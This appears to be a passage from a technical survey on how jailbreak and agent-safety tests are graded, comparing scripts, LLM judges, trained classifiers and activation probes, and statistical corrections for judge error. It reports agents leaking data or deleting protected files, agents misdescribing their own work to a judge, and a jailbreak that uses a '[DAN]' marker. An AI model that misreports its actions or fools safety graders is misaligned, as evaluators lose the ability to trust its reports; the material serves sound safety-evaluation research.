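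The stricter criterion lowers the ASR for copyright requests, but it also makes the rate depend on how much of the texts the target model has memorized. The largest models had higher rates, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that smaller ones can't reproduce the texts. A low rate could therefore reflect either refusals or poor recall.

Text comparison would have avoided most of the instability that Zhang found when a judge graded answers to these requests, because a hash comparison doesn't use a prompt whose wording could change the grade. The tester still has to decide how much overlap counts as copying.

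A similar check in garak detects leaks of a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. It splits the instructions into short runs of characters and calculates the share that appear in the answer. An exact copy scores 1, and a copy with minor wording changes scores about 0.85. But a translation would score close to 0 even if it revealed every instruction.

Testers can also plant a string that the model would have no other reason to output, such as a random code in a confidential file. The chance that a model would write a given string of 20 random letters by accident is 1 in 26²⁰, or about 1 in 2 × 10²⁸. False successes therefore don't accumulate over many tries, whereas they do with a judge that wrongly flags even 0.1% of harmless answers. But a simple search will miss the code if the model leaks it with a space between the letters.

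Checking for a planted string is less useful when the string isn't itself the harm. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes a check for the marker "[DAN]", which one attack tells the model to put before its answers. The marker suggests that the model has accepted the attacker's instructions, but the check misses harmful answers without it. According to the documentation, such a check may score low because it wasn't designed to cover some kinds of success, even if it works as intended.

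### Checking what an agent did

Agents often do harm through their actions, and a program can check for the effects. The tester sets up a closed environment with files, accounts and websites, and lets the agent work on a task. A script then checks whether a forbidden change has occurred. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, uses such checks, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

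A program can grade a task when a single fact determines whether the result is unsafe. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) has 50 tasks in which a malicious pop-up appears on the agent's screen, and a program records an unsafe result if the agent clicks inside it. The other 250 tasks had no such simple test, and GPT-4o judged the full record of the agent's actions.

AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, uses both scripts and a language-model judge to grade a task. The scripts check which functions the agent called, in what order and with what arguments. The judge answers only narrow questions that a script can't settle, such as whether a message the agent wrote is abusive. It therefore has far fewer chances to make a mistake than if it had to decide whether the whole run was harmful.

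*SafeMCP* (2026) reports that two co-authors reviewed a subset of AgentHarm results by hand and agreed with the automatic scoring every time. Their agreement is good evidence that the program applies its checklist correctly, but weaker evidence that the checklist captures the harm, because a reviewer who follows the same list will reach the same verdict even if the list omits something important.

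Program checks also don't rely on an agent's running description of its own work, which can mislead a judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that judges give credit for failed tasks when the agent narrates them well. In a safety test, a judge could similarly accept an agent's statement that it had tidied a folder when it had deleted protected files. A script that lists the folder's contents would show that the files were missing, regardless of what the agent said.

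### How program checks compare with judges

The clearest comparison comes from ordinary office and computing tasks, not safety tests. For *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with an average of 6.9 program checks per task. They had people label 120 completed runs, then compared those labels with the results of the program checks and with the grades of a judge that read the agent's reasoning and actions and chose which screenshots to inspect.

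The program checks matched the human verdict on 113 of the 120 tasks, and the judge matched it on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the program checks matched 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. A task succeeds only if every item passes, so one wrong item can change the verdict. Many of the judge's errors involved details that are hard to see in a screenshot, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

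The program needed considerable debugging to gain its lead over the judge. Before the final round of repairs, its checks agreed with people on 85.2% of the same tasks, or about 102 out of 120, only seven more than the judge. Wei and colleagues looked for faults by running an agent on 450 simpler tasks and comparing the program's verdicts with a language model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checks were at fault in 76 of them. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of these faults. This method can't reveal a fault when the program and the language model make the same mistake.

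The comparison also favours program checks because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that a script couldn't fully grade. In a drawing program, for instance, a script can check that an arrow exists but may not be able to check whether it visibly connects the right two boxes.

Language-model judges are at a disadvantage partly because they have a limited view of what they are grading. *AJ-Bench* (2026) compared ordinary judges with judges that could use tools and inspect the environment. This access raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, by 0.13. A judge that can open a spreadsheet doesn't have to rely on a screenshot of it, but its verdicts can still vary between runs.

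### When scripts and judges rank models differently

In safety tests, a script and a judge can lead to opposite conclusions about which agents are dangerous. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks involving files, web browsers, code and messages from simulated colleagues. After each run, a Python script checked the environment for a specified harm, such as a deleted file or leaked data. GPT-4.1 separately judged the agent's reasoning and actions, and counted unsafe attempts even if they failed.

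The first two columns below give the share of runs that each method labeled unsafe, excluding runs in which the agent never reached the risky part of the task. The third gives the share of tasks in which the judge flagged no problem but the script detected harm.

| Model | Judge | Script | Judge safe, script unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51.2% | 32.9% | 9.2% |
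| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.2% | 32.4% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.8% | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% | 5.7% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% | 6.6% |

On the judge's scores, o3-mini looks the most dangerous and Claude Sonnet 4 the safest. On the script's, o3-mini has the lowest rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 have the two highest. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.79, which overstates the conflict because five of the script's rates lie within about half a point of each other. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 are still well above those five.

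One likely reason is that the script counts only completed harm. If a weak agent tries to leak a document but fails to log in, the judge rates it unsafe and the script rates it safe. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were among the most capable agents in the test, so they may have completed more of the harmful actions they attempted. Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a model's unsafe rate, as measured by the script, could rise as the model becomes more capable, even if it is no more willing to do harm.

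For Claude Sonnet 4, the two methods give the same overall rate but often differ on individual runs. The judge passed at least 30% of the runs in which the script found harm. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call such disagreements rare, which is fair across all tasks but not among the harmful ones. In many of these disagreements, the judge overlooked passwords or other security details.

Human labels suggest that both the judge and the script miss many unsafe runs. Two experts labelled a random sample of 100 GPT-4o runs and called 72% of them unsafe. The judge called only 36% of them unsafe, partly because it often wrongly decided that an agent had failed before reaching the risky step. The paper doesn't compare the script with these labels. The script's rate of 32.6% is about 18% of all GPT-4o runs if the excluded runs count as harmless. Some of the gap between that and the experts' 72% must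 come from the script's stricter criterion, which ignores attempts.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports 94% agreement for the combination of script and judge. In the original paper, 94% is the agreement between the two human experts, so it isn't evidence for the combined method.

### Harms that nobody specified

A script detects only the harms that its author anticipated. If it checks whether an agent deleted a protected file, it will pass an agent that leaves the file in place but emails it to a stranger. The tester can add another check once someone notices the problem, but until then the script will wrongly pass every such run. A judge might detect an unanticipated harm in the record of the agent's actions.

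A rule's errors are easier to trace than a judge's because people can read the rule. Anyone who reads garak's malware check can see that it flags harmless code, whereas the reason for a judge's verdict is often unclear. Correcting a check can still take several attempts. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that they had to revise their scripts after seeing what agents did, because the agents found unsafe routes that the first versions missed.

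Running a script costs almost nothing, but writing one takes work for each new task. Vijayvargiya and colleagues wrote 80 tasks and their scripts by hand, then used GPT-4o to produce variations that kept the same core problem. *GroundEval* (2026), which proposes replacing judges with fixed checks in tests of agents, leaves reducing the effort of writing those checks to future work. It predicts that the limits of permitted behaviour will be harder to specify when several agents work together or a task takes many steps.

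When a script can check for a harm, a tester can use both the script and a model judge, and count a run as unsafe if either flags it. In *OpenAgentSafety*, this would raise Claude Sonnet 4's unsafe rate from 49% to at least 64%, and GPT-4o's from 66% to at least 71%. The gap between the two models would shrink because the judge missed more completed harms in Claude's runs. The combined rate would also include every false alarm from either grader, so someone would still need to read a sample of the flagged runs.

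## Are trained safety classifiers better graders?

Trained safety classifiers take little compute to run and give repeatable verdicts, but they aren't consistently more accurate than prompted judges. They do best on answers that their own developers chose and labelled. Many were also trained on a larger language model's verdicts, so they may share its bias.

### Encoders, moderation services and fine-tuned language models

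The simplest classifiers are text encoders, small networks that read a whole text in one pass and return a score for each label, but can't write text. Mazeika and colleagues tested one from 2023, and it agreed with human labels on 75% of answers, compared with 93% for their own classifier. The encoder was right on only 35% of the answers that were harmful but unrelated to the request, which should count as failed attacks.

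Newer encoders do better. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained an encoder called LeanGuard and tested it on 13 public test sets of harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. It had an average F1 score of 82.9%, compared with 82.1% for GuardReasoner-1B, a language model three times its size that writes out its reasoning before each verdict and needed about a hundred times as much computation. However, LeanGuard scored lower on answers from HarmBench, the test set closest to ordinary jailbreak grading, with 81.6% to GuardReasoner-1B's 84.5%. LeanGuard's low computation also assumes an input of at most 512 tokens, so it could miss harm that appears late in a long answer.

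Moderation services, such as OpenAI's, run on the provider's servers and return scores for the provider's own categories. They check for harmful language more than harmful help, and they make poor graders of jailbreaks. Souly and colleagues tested OpenAI's service on answers that people had rated above zero for usefulness to an attacker. Its scores were off by 0.76 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, so it must have passed most of these answers as harmless.

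Most classifiers that red-teaming researchers use are language models fine-tuned on labelled examples. The HarmBench classifier is based on Meta's Llama 2 13B, and the StrongREJECT classifier on Google's Gemma 2B. Llama Guard 3 is based on Llama 3.1, according to *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026). These classifiers read the request and the answer and then produce a word such as "yes" or "unsafe", much as a prompted judge does, so only the encoders are a different kind of grader.

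Like judges, these classifiers sometimes fail to give a readable verdict. When Yang and colleagues ran seven of them on 35,508 Chinese answers, Nvidia's NeMo Guard produced 625 outputs that fitted no label, and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, produced 119.

### How the HarmBench classifier learned to grade

The HarmBench classifier receives the request, the answer and a written list of criteria. If the request refers to a longer document, it gets that too. The criteria rule out vague or very short answers, harmful answers to some other request, and answers that only discuss the harmful act. Mazeika and colleagues trained the classifier in five steps:

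1. They had people label about 600 answers from their own attack experiments.
2. They adjusted a GPT-4 prompt until its verdicts closely matched those labels.
3. They used templates to get 10,000 to 15,000 new answers from between 10 and 20 chat models.
4. GPT-4 and the current version of the classifier both graded the new answers. Whenever they disagreed, the answer went into a training pool with GPT-4's label.
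5. They retrained the original Llama 2 model on the whole pool.

They repeated the last three steps 15 times. Agreement with GPT-4 rose steadily, and so did accuracy on the human labels.

The classifier learned from GPT-4's labels, not from the human labels, which shaped the GPT-4 prompt. In the fourth step, if the classifier was right about an answer and GPT-4 was wrong, the answer entered the pool with the wrong label, and the next version of the classifier was trained on it.

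The classifier reached 93% agreement with people. The same paper reports 88% for GPT-4, but with a prompt from an earlier study by another team, so the comparison doesn't show that the classifier outperformed the GPT-4 prompt used to train it.

### Bias inherited from the labels

Other developers have also trained classifiers on a language model's labels. Souly and colleagues trained theirs on about 15,000 answers labelled by their own prompted judge. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to label the model-written answers in its training data. When people then labelled a sample of 500 items, GPT-4 matched the human majority on 95% of refusal labels but only 82% of labels for whether an answer was harmful.

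Some of that 18% is probably honest disagreement, since three annotators on the WildGuard test set reached a kappa of only 0.50 on whether answers were harmful. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether GPT-4 was too strict or too lenient, which would determine the bias of a classifier trained on its labels.

Random mistakes in the training labels harm a classifier only a little. Suppose a teacher mislabels 30% of answers at random. Harmful answers are still labeled "harmful" 70% of the time, so a classifier that learns the more common label for each kind of answer will usually be right. LeanGuard's average F1 score fell from 83.0% to 80.6% when Na corrupted 30% of its training labels.

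Consistent mistakes don't average out. If the teacher labels every harmful story as harmless, nothing in the training data corrects the error, and the classifier learns to make it too. Training therefore removes much of the teacher's variance but preserves its bias. The StrongREJECT results fit this account but don't prove it. The classifier's ranking of attacks matched the human ranking slightly better than its teacher's did (a correlation of 0.90 against 0.85). On average, both scored answers within about 0.02 of the human ratings, so this teacher had little overall bias to pass on.

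Teacher models also change labels that people or other models assigned earlier. In *Protect* (2025), a teacher model changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly from "failed" to "passed". The paper treats these changes as corrections, and many may be. But they also move the classifier towards the teacher's criterion, and a teacher that was merely more lenient than the original labellers would have produced the same pattern.

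To detect bias that a classifier inherited from its teacher, a developer needs test labels from another source. For this reason, *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) did not use its teacher to label the test set. Otherwise, its scores would have measured agreement with the teacher, and a perfect copy of a biased teacher would have scored 100%.

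Human checks can be too lenient as well. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, two reviewers checked whether 128 training labels were correct and matched their written explanations, and they accepted all but one. Reviewers who see a label and an argument for it will probably accept more borderline cases than people who label the answer from scratch. Rao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on their test set and rechecked the human labels wherever GPT-4 disagreed. Any corrections could only bring the labels closer to GPT-4's verdicts, which favours GPT-4 and probably the classifier that GPT-4 was used to train.

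### One classifier and three judges on 596 answers

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with three small prompted judges on 596 of the human-labelled HarmBench answers. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. The judges' precision ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

We can calculate how this affects the attack success rate (ASR) from the published counts, which imply that people labelled 270 of the answers harmful.

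| Grader | Harmful answers caught | False alarms | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 270 | – | 45.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 175 | 41 | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 3 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16 | 2 | 3.0% |

The same answers give an attack success rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the grader. The classifier's figure is closest to the human one, at 7.6 points above it, while all three judges' figures are below it. Gao recommends choosing a dedicated classifier over a prompted judge.

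The comparison favours the classifier, however. Its developers used these answers to tune the prompt used to train it, and its instructions contain the criteria the human labellers followed. Gao asked the judges one short question about whether the answer complied with the request, and didn't tune the wording. The judges had to reply with a single word, and the largest has only 7 billion parameters. Gao left testing frontier judges to future work.

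Gao also found more errors in the classifier than its developers did, 59 rather than 41. Gao ran a compressed version to save memory, but it gave the same verdict as the original on 98.7% of the answers, so compression can explain at most about eight of the 18 extra errors. The two teams may have used different rules to turn the annotators' votes into final labels.

The classifier doesn't always overcount. In the test by Wan and colleagues, where about 5% of answers were harmful, its misses far outnumbered its false alarms, so its ASR was too low. If it had flagged 16% of the harmless answers, as it did in Gao's test, its ASR would have been about 20%.

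WildGuard can also understate or overstate the ASR, partly because it returns separate verdicts on whether an answer is a refusal and whether it is harmful. Its harm verdicts greatly understated the ASR on the Chinese answers that Yang and colleagues collected. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* used its refusal verdicts instead, and a check against human labels showed that it often mistook refusals for compliance and rarely did the reverse. A tester who uses WildGuard therefore has to report which verdict the ASR is based on.

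Gao's experiments also show that deliberate manipulation can mislead both trained classifiers and prompted judges.

### Classifiers against stronger judges

Other tests have compared classifiers with better judges. The table lists the best classifier and the best prompted judge in each test, and who supplied the labelled answers. The figures for *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) come from a check of the graders it used to measure attacks.

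| Test | Measure | Classifier | Prompted judge | Source of the labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Agreement | HarmBench, 93% | GPT-4, 88% | Classifier's developers |
| Rao and colleagues | F1 | WildGuard, 95% | GPT-4, 91% | Classifier's developers |
| Gao | Agreement | HarmBench, 90% | Phi-3.5 mini, 77% | Classifier's developers |
| Souly and colleagues | Average error (lower is better) | StrongREJECT, 0.084 | StrongREJECT, 0.077 | Developers of both |
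| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, two samples | Agreement | HarmBench, 82% and 90% | GPT-4, 81% and 85% | Neither |
| Wan and colleagues | Kappa | Llama Guard 3, 0.79 | GPT-4o, 0.81 | Neither |
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | Kappa | Llama Guard 3, 0.90 | Mistral 7B, 0.94 | Neither |

The classifier scores higher than the judge in all three tests that use its own developers' answers. In the three tests with independent answers, the classifier scores higher in one and the judge in two, all by small margins. The last row has so few answers that the gap could easily be due to chance. Llama Guard 3 made five errors on the 97 answers with stored verdicts, each time flagging an answer that both human raters considered safe.

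The last row also conflicts with Gao's results. Prompted Mistral 7B agreed with people better than either of the two classifiers it was compared with, although it is about the same size as the Qwen judge that caught only 17% of harmful answers. The difference could come from the prompt, the model or the answers, but the result does show that a small judge doesn't necessarily miss most of the harm.

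None of these tests includes a frontier judge from 2026, so they don't show whether the best current judges grade better than the classifiers. Existing classifiers can't have improved since the tests, because their weights are fixed.

### Repeatability, cost and ageing

Fixed weights are also the main attraction of a classifier. Mazeika and colleagues built the HarmBench classifier partly to avoid the unannounced updates that can affect commercial judges, and anyone who has downloaded it can run the same version years later. Repeated runs will also give almost exactly the same verdicts if the tester compares the classifier's scores for "yes" and "no" directly instead of sampling a word.

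A classifier costs far less to run than a large judge model that reasons at length, but small commercial judges are already cheap. Souly and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, they could generate and grade answers for a dozen attacks on their 313 requests for less than $1. Their own classifier ran at about the same speed on a single graphics card. Cost is therefore a weak reason to choose a classifier for grading a few thousand answers, but a much stronger one when an attack makes millions of tries.

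A classifier's definition of harm is harder to change than a judge's, because the classifier has learned its developers' categories and may ignore new instructions. Some developers have made their classifiers more adjustable. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier with a middle label, "controversial", which testers can count as unsafe in strict mode or safe in loose mode. On Yang and colleagues' Chinese answers, strict mode raised the share of harmful answers caught from 45% to 60%, but also raised the share of safe answers wrongly flagged from 7% to 15%. *GLiGuard* (2026) predicts the type of harm and the type of attack separately, then combines the predictions using fixed rules. A tester could in principle change those rules without retraining the model.

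Classifiers also become outdated as target models start to write differently. The HarmBench classifier's training data came from chat models available by early 2024. Retraining would help, and it needn't take much data. LeanGuard trained on a quarter of its examples reached an average F1 score of 81.4%, only 1.5 points below the version trained on all of them. But a retrained classifier's results aren't directly comparable with the old one's. A developer who wants to track a model's safety over several years would have to keep using the old classifier or regrade the earlier answers with the new one.

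### Overconfident scores

Most classifiers can report a probability with each verdict. A tester might use this probability to set a stricter cutoff or to pick out answers with uncertain verdicts for a person to read. Both uses work best if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that verdicts reported with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured this for nine classifiers. They sorted the verdicts into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

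ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in group m and N is the total. Suppose a classifier gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 20 with 65% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 13%.

Across four sets of answers, the classifiers' average errors ranged from 11% for MD-Judge to 28% for the HarmBench classifier. Several classifiers gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, whether or not the verdicts were right. A tester who sends only low-confidence verdicts for human review would therefore miss many mistakes.

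The HarmBench classifier's average error hides a large difference between datasets. Its error was 15% on HarmBench answers and 53% on WildGuard's test set. If nearly all its verdicts on the WildGuard set were highly confident, it must have been wrong about half the time, which is a much bigger problem than overconfidence. One likely cause is that the WildGuard set includes harmless requests. The classifier mainly checks whether an answer carries out a harmful request, so it may flag a helpful answer to a harmless one.

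Temperature scaling is a common way to make scores less extreme. If d is the gap between the classifier's raw scores for "harmful" and "harmless", the adjusted probability of harm is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

With d = 4, the probability is 98% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 2. A larger T moves every probability towards 50% but never past it, so the verdicts stay the same at the usual 50% cutoff. Temperature scaling therefore can't correct an ASR. It also improved the confidence scores only modestly, lowering the average calibration error on answers by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight of the nine classifiers and raising it for MD-Judge.

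When Na set the cutoffs so that each grader wrongly flagged 1% of harmless cases, LeanGuard caught 45% of the harmful ones and the reasoning model caught 10%. The reasoning model's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to separate strong cases from weak ones. But LeanGuard still missed 55% of harmful cases at this cutoff, so it would badly understate most attack success rates.

Liu and colleagues also found that the request can affect how a classifier rates the answer. They replaced answers with a single blank space, which can't be harmful. For safe requests, three versions of Llama Guard gave the blank answer a probability of being safe of about 63% on average. For unsafe requests, the probability fell to between 16% and 29%. Nearly every request in a jailbreak test is unsafe, so this would raise the ASR. Blank answers are an odd test, though, and the effect is probably weaker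 when the answer contains a clear refusal.

The classifiers' accuracy also varied with the target model. Eight of the nine, including Llama Guard, had their lowest F1 score on answers from Meta's Llama 2. Llama 2 refused most of the attacks, and F1 tends to fall when harmful answers are rare. This explanation is more likely than the one Liu and colleagues suggest, which is that some classifiers had learned from too narrow a source. Llama Guard was trained on answers from Meta's own models, so narrow training would not explain its low score on Llama 2.

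### Reading the target model's activations

Some classifiers read the target model's internal activations instead of its text. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses probes to block harmful answers while the model is still writing them. The model has already computed the activations, so the probes need very little extra computation.

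Probes can be accurate. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), small networks that read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. But measuring an attack success rate requires recognising harmful answers, which is harder than recognising harmful requests.

*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with the combined scores of three text-based safety classifiers on two tasks. In detecting harmful requests, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.98 and the classifiers 0.90. In detecting harmful behaviour, which is the task that matters for grading, the probes did no better than the classifiers, at 0.83 against 0.84.

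In a later experiment, the same team trained new probes to predict directly whether the model would answer harmfully. Their AUROC ranged from 0.89 for Qwen3 to 0.98 for Llama 3.1. For one violent request that Llama refused, a probe for harmful requests gave a score of 0.998 and the new probe gave 0.069, so the new probe had learned more than the subject of the request.

These probes have two problems as graders. First, they read only the prompt and predict before the model writes anything, so if the model answers the same prompt 100 times and complies once, all 100 answers get the same score. Second, the labels came from other safety models, so a high AUROC shows that the probe predicts those models' verdicts, including any mistakes they share.

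*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a probe trained on one model still worked on later versions of it, but a cutoff chosen on one dataset didn't suit another. On a separate set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) concludes that probes lose their apparent advantage over the model's own behaviour when both have the same false alarm rate.

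Probes are also awkward for comparing target models. Unrelated models have different activations, so each needs its own probe, and each probe has its own error rates. Two equally safe models could get different ASRs just because their probes differ. A text classifier's error rates can also vary between models, but at least the same classifier grades both sets of answers.

Probes are more promising when the text itself is misleading, as with the deliberately wrong answers that Panfilov and colleagues studied. A developer with access to the model's activations could use a probe to check answers that a text-based grader has flagged.

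## How can a measured rate be corrected for the judge's errors?

A tester who knows how often a judge misses harmful answers and how often it flags harmless ones can estimate the true attack success rate (ASR) from the measured one. Epidemiologists have long used the same arithmetic to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The two error rates are hard to estimate because doing so requires human labels and the rates can differ between target models.

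### Working back from the measured rate

On average, the measured rate p follows the rule given earlier, where α is the true share of harmful answers:

p = sensitivity × α + (1 − specificity) × (1 − α)

The same judge can overstate a low ASR and understate a high one. If 5% of the answers are harmful, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 correctly flags 4.5% of all answers and wrongly flags another 4.75%, for a measured ASR of 9.25%. If 60% are harmful, it correctly flags 54% and wrongly flags 2%, for a measured ASR of 56%. Its two kinds of error cancel out when a third of the answers are harmful.

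Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve the equation for α:

α = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. It corrects the measured 9.25% to 0.0425/0.85, or 5%, and the measured 56% to 0.51/0.85, or 60%.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. When J is 0, the measured rate carries no information about the true one.

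The formula also gives a negative number when the measured rate is lower than the judge's false positive rate. A slightly negative result is usually due to chance, and the tester can report it as zero. A very negative one means that the judge's error rates on these answers differ from the ones used in the formula. For example, correcting the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark's reported attack success rate of 18.65% with the published error rates of its judge panel gives −42%.

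### The margin of error

The corrected rate is uncertain because the tester judged a limited number of answers and estimated the error rates from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues combine these in one large-sample formula, where n is the number of judged answers and the calibration set has m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful ones:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + α² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

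Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers, the measured rate is 9.25%, and the calibration set has 200 harmless and 50 harmful answers. The three terms in the brackets are 0.000084, 0.000214 and 0.000005. Dividing their sum by 0.85² gives 0.00042, and the square root of that is the standard error, 2.05 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so the corrected ASR is 5% plus or minus 4 percentage points.

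The usual interval around the raw rate runs from about 7.5% to 11%. It is less than half as wide as the corrected interval, but it excludes the true value. If the judge graded 100,000 answers, the usual interval would narrow to between 9.1% and 9.4% and still exclude the true value. The corrected interval would narrow only to ±3.4 points, because the uncertainty from the human labels would remain.

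In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors happened to cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They used a slightly adjusted formula that adds a few imaginary answers to each count to help with small samples. In the example above, this formula gives an interval from 0.4% to 8.9%. When Lee and colleagues tested the correction on real votes about which of two chatbots gave the better answer, it removed most of the bias for all six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

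In the example, about 70% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Because nearly all the answers are harmless, a small error in the false positive rate has a large effect on the corrected rate, while an error in the sensitivity has little. Labelling 125 answers of each kind instead would widen the margin from ±4.0 to ±4.8 points. If the true rate were 60%, the sensitivity would matter more, so labels on harmful answers would be more useful.

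The 50 harmful answers are hard to collect. At a true rate of 5%, a person would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen answers to find them, which would already give a direct estimate of the rate to within ±1.4 points without any judge. Reading only the answers the judge flagged is quicker, but it would make the judge's sensitivity look perfect because it leaves out every harmful answer the judge missed. Testers are therefore likely to take harmful answers from an older dataset or another target model.

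### Multiplying by precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. The product equals sensitivity × α, so it is too low unless the judge catches every successful attack. In the example, it gives 4.5% instead of 5%, and 54% instead of 60%.

The errors are that small only if the tester measured precision on the same mix of answers. The example judge's precision is 49% when 5% of answers are harmful and 96% when 60% are. Applying the 49% to the second model would turn its measured 56% into 27%, less than half the true rate. If the tester instead applied the 96% to the first model, its measured 9.25% would fall only to 8.9%, although the true rate is 5%.

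Precision correction is still useful when nobody has labelled any of the answers the judge marked as harmless. It then estimates only the harm the judge detected, so the true rate is probably higher.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a general statistical method from 2023, skips sensitivity and specificity and estimates the judge's average error directly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, set it out for judges. The tester labels a random sample of the answers and calculates

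corrected rate = judge's rate on the unlabelled answers + (human rate − judge's rate, both on the labelled answers)

Suppose people label 250 randomly chosen answers and call 12 of them harmful (4.8%), while the judge flags 22 of the same answers (8.8%). The judge's rate is 4 percentage points too high on this sample. If it flags 9.25% of another 1,000 answers, subtracting those 4 points gives a corrected rate of 5.25%.

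A tester can correct a judge's scores without knowing why the judge errs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) illustrates this with simulated data on two versions of a tool that gives written feedback on practice job interviews. The judge favored longer text and the better version wrote shorter feedback, so the judge's scores showed no difference between the two. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels per version revealed the improvement, although the method was given no information about length.

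The plain version of the method can make an estimate worse, because it adds the judge's noise to that of the labelled sample. A tuned version, called PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

corrected rate = human rate on labelled answers + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled − judge's rate on labelled)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain version, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones. Here it is about 0.38, so the corrected rate is 4.8% + 0.38 × 0.45%, or about 5.0%.

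We can compare the methods using the formulas from Lee and colleagues and from Dorner and colleagues. For every row, we assume the example judge and 250 randomly chosen human labels. For every row except the first, we also assume 1,000 more answers that only the judge graded.

| Method | Margin, true rate 5% | Margin, true rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.7 points | ±6.1 points |
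| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.9 | ±5.4 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | ±3.3 | ±4.6 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | ±2.2 | ±4.0 |

At a true rate of 5%, the 250 human labels alone give a better estimate than the Rogan–Gladen estimator or the plain version. Lee and colleagues derive that, if a judge has equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 96% for their method to beat human labels alone at this rate, even with unlimited judged answers. At a true rate of 50%, the threshold is about 85%. None of the seven judges they tried on the chatbot votes was good enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

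Prediction-powered inference has its own weakness: it requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the ones being measured. The earlier calibration set, with 200 harmless and 50 harmful answers, is not a random sample. People labelled 20% of that set harmful, and the judge would flag 22%, so the method would subtract 2 points from 9.25% and give 7.25%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator still gives 5%, because it measures the judge's errors separately on harmful and harmless answers. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

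### Error rates borrowed from another model

Because of that same property, evaluators can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new target model, provided the rates are the same for every model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that answer length, style or the type of prompt could break this assumption, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the correction can then fail.

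Suppose a tester measures the example judge's error rates on model B, which gives harmful answers 8% of the time. Model A gives harmful answers only 5% of the time, but it refuses in an unusual style, so the judge's specificity on its answers is 0.90 instead of 0.95. The judge flags 14% of A's answers and 11.8% of B's. Correcting both rates with the error rates measured on B gives 10.6% for A and 8% for B, so the safer model still looks more dangerous.

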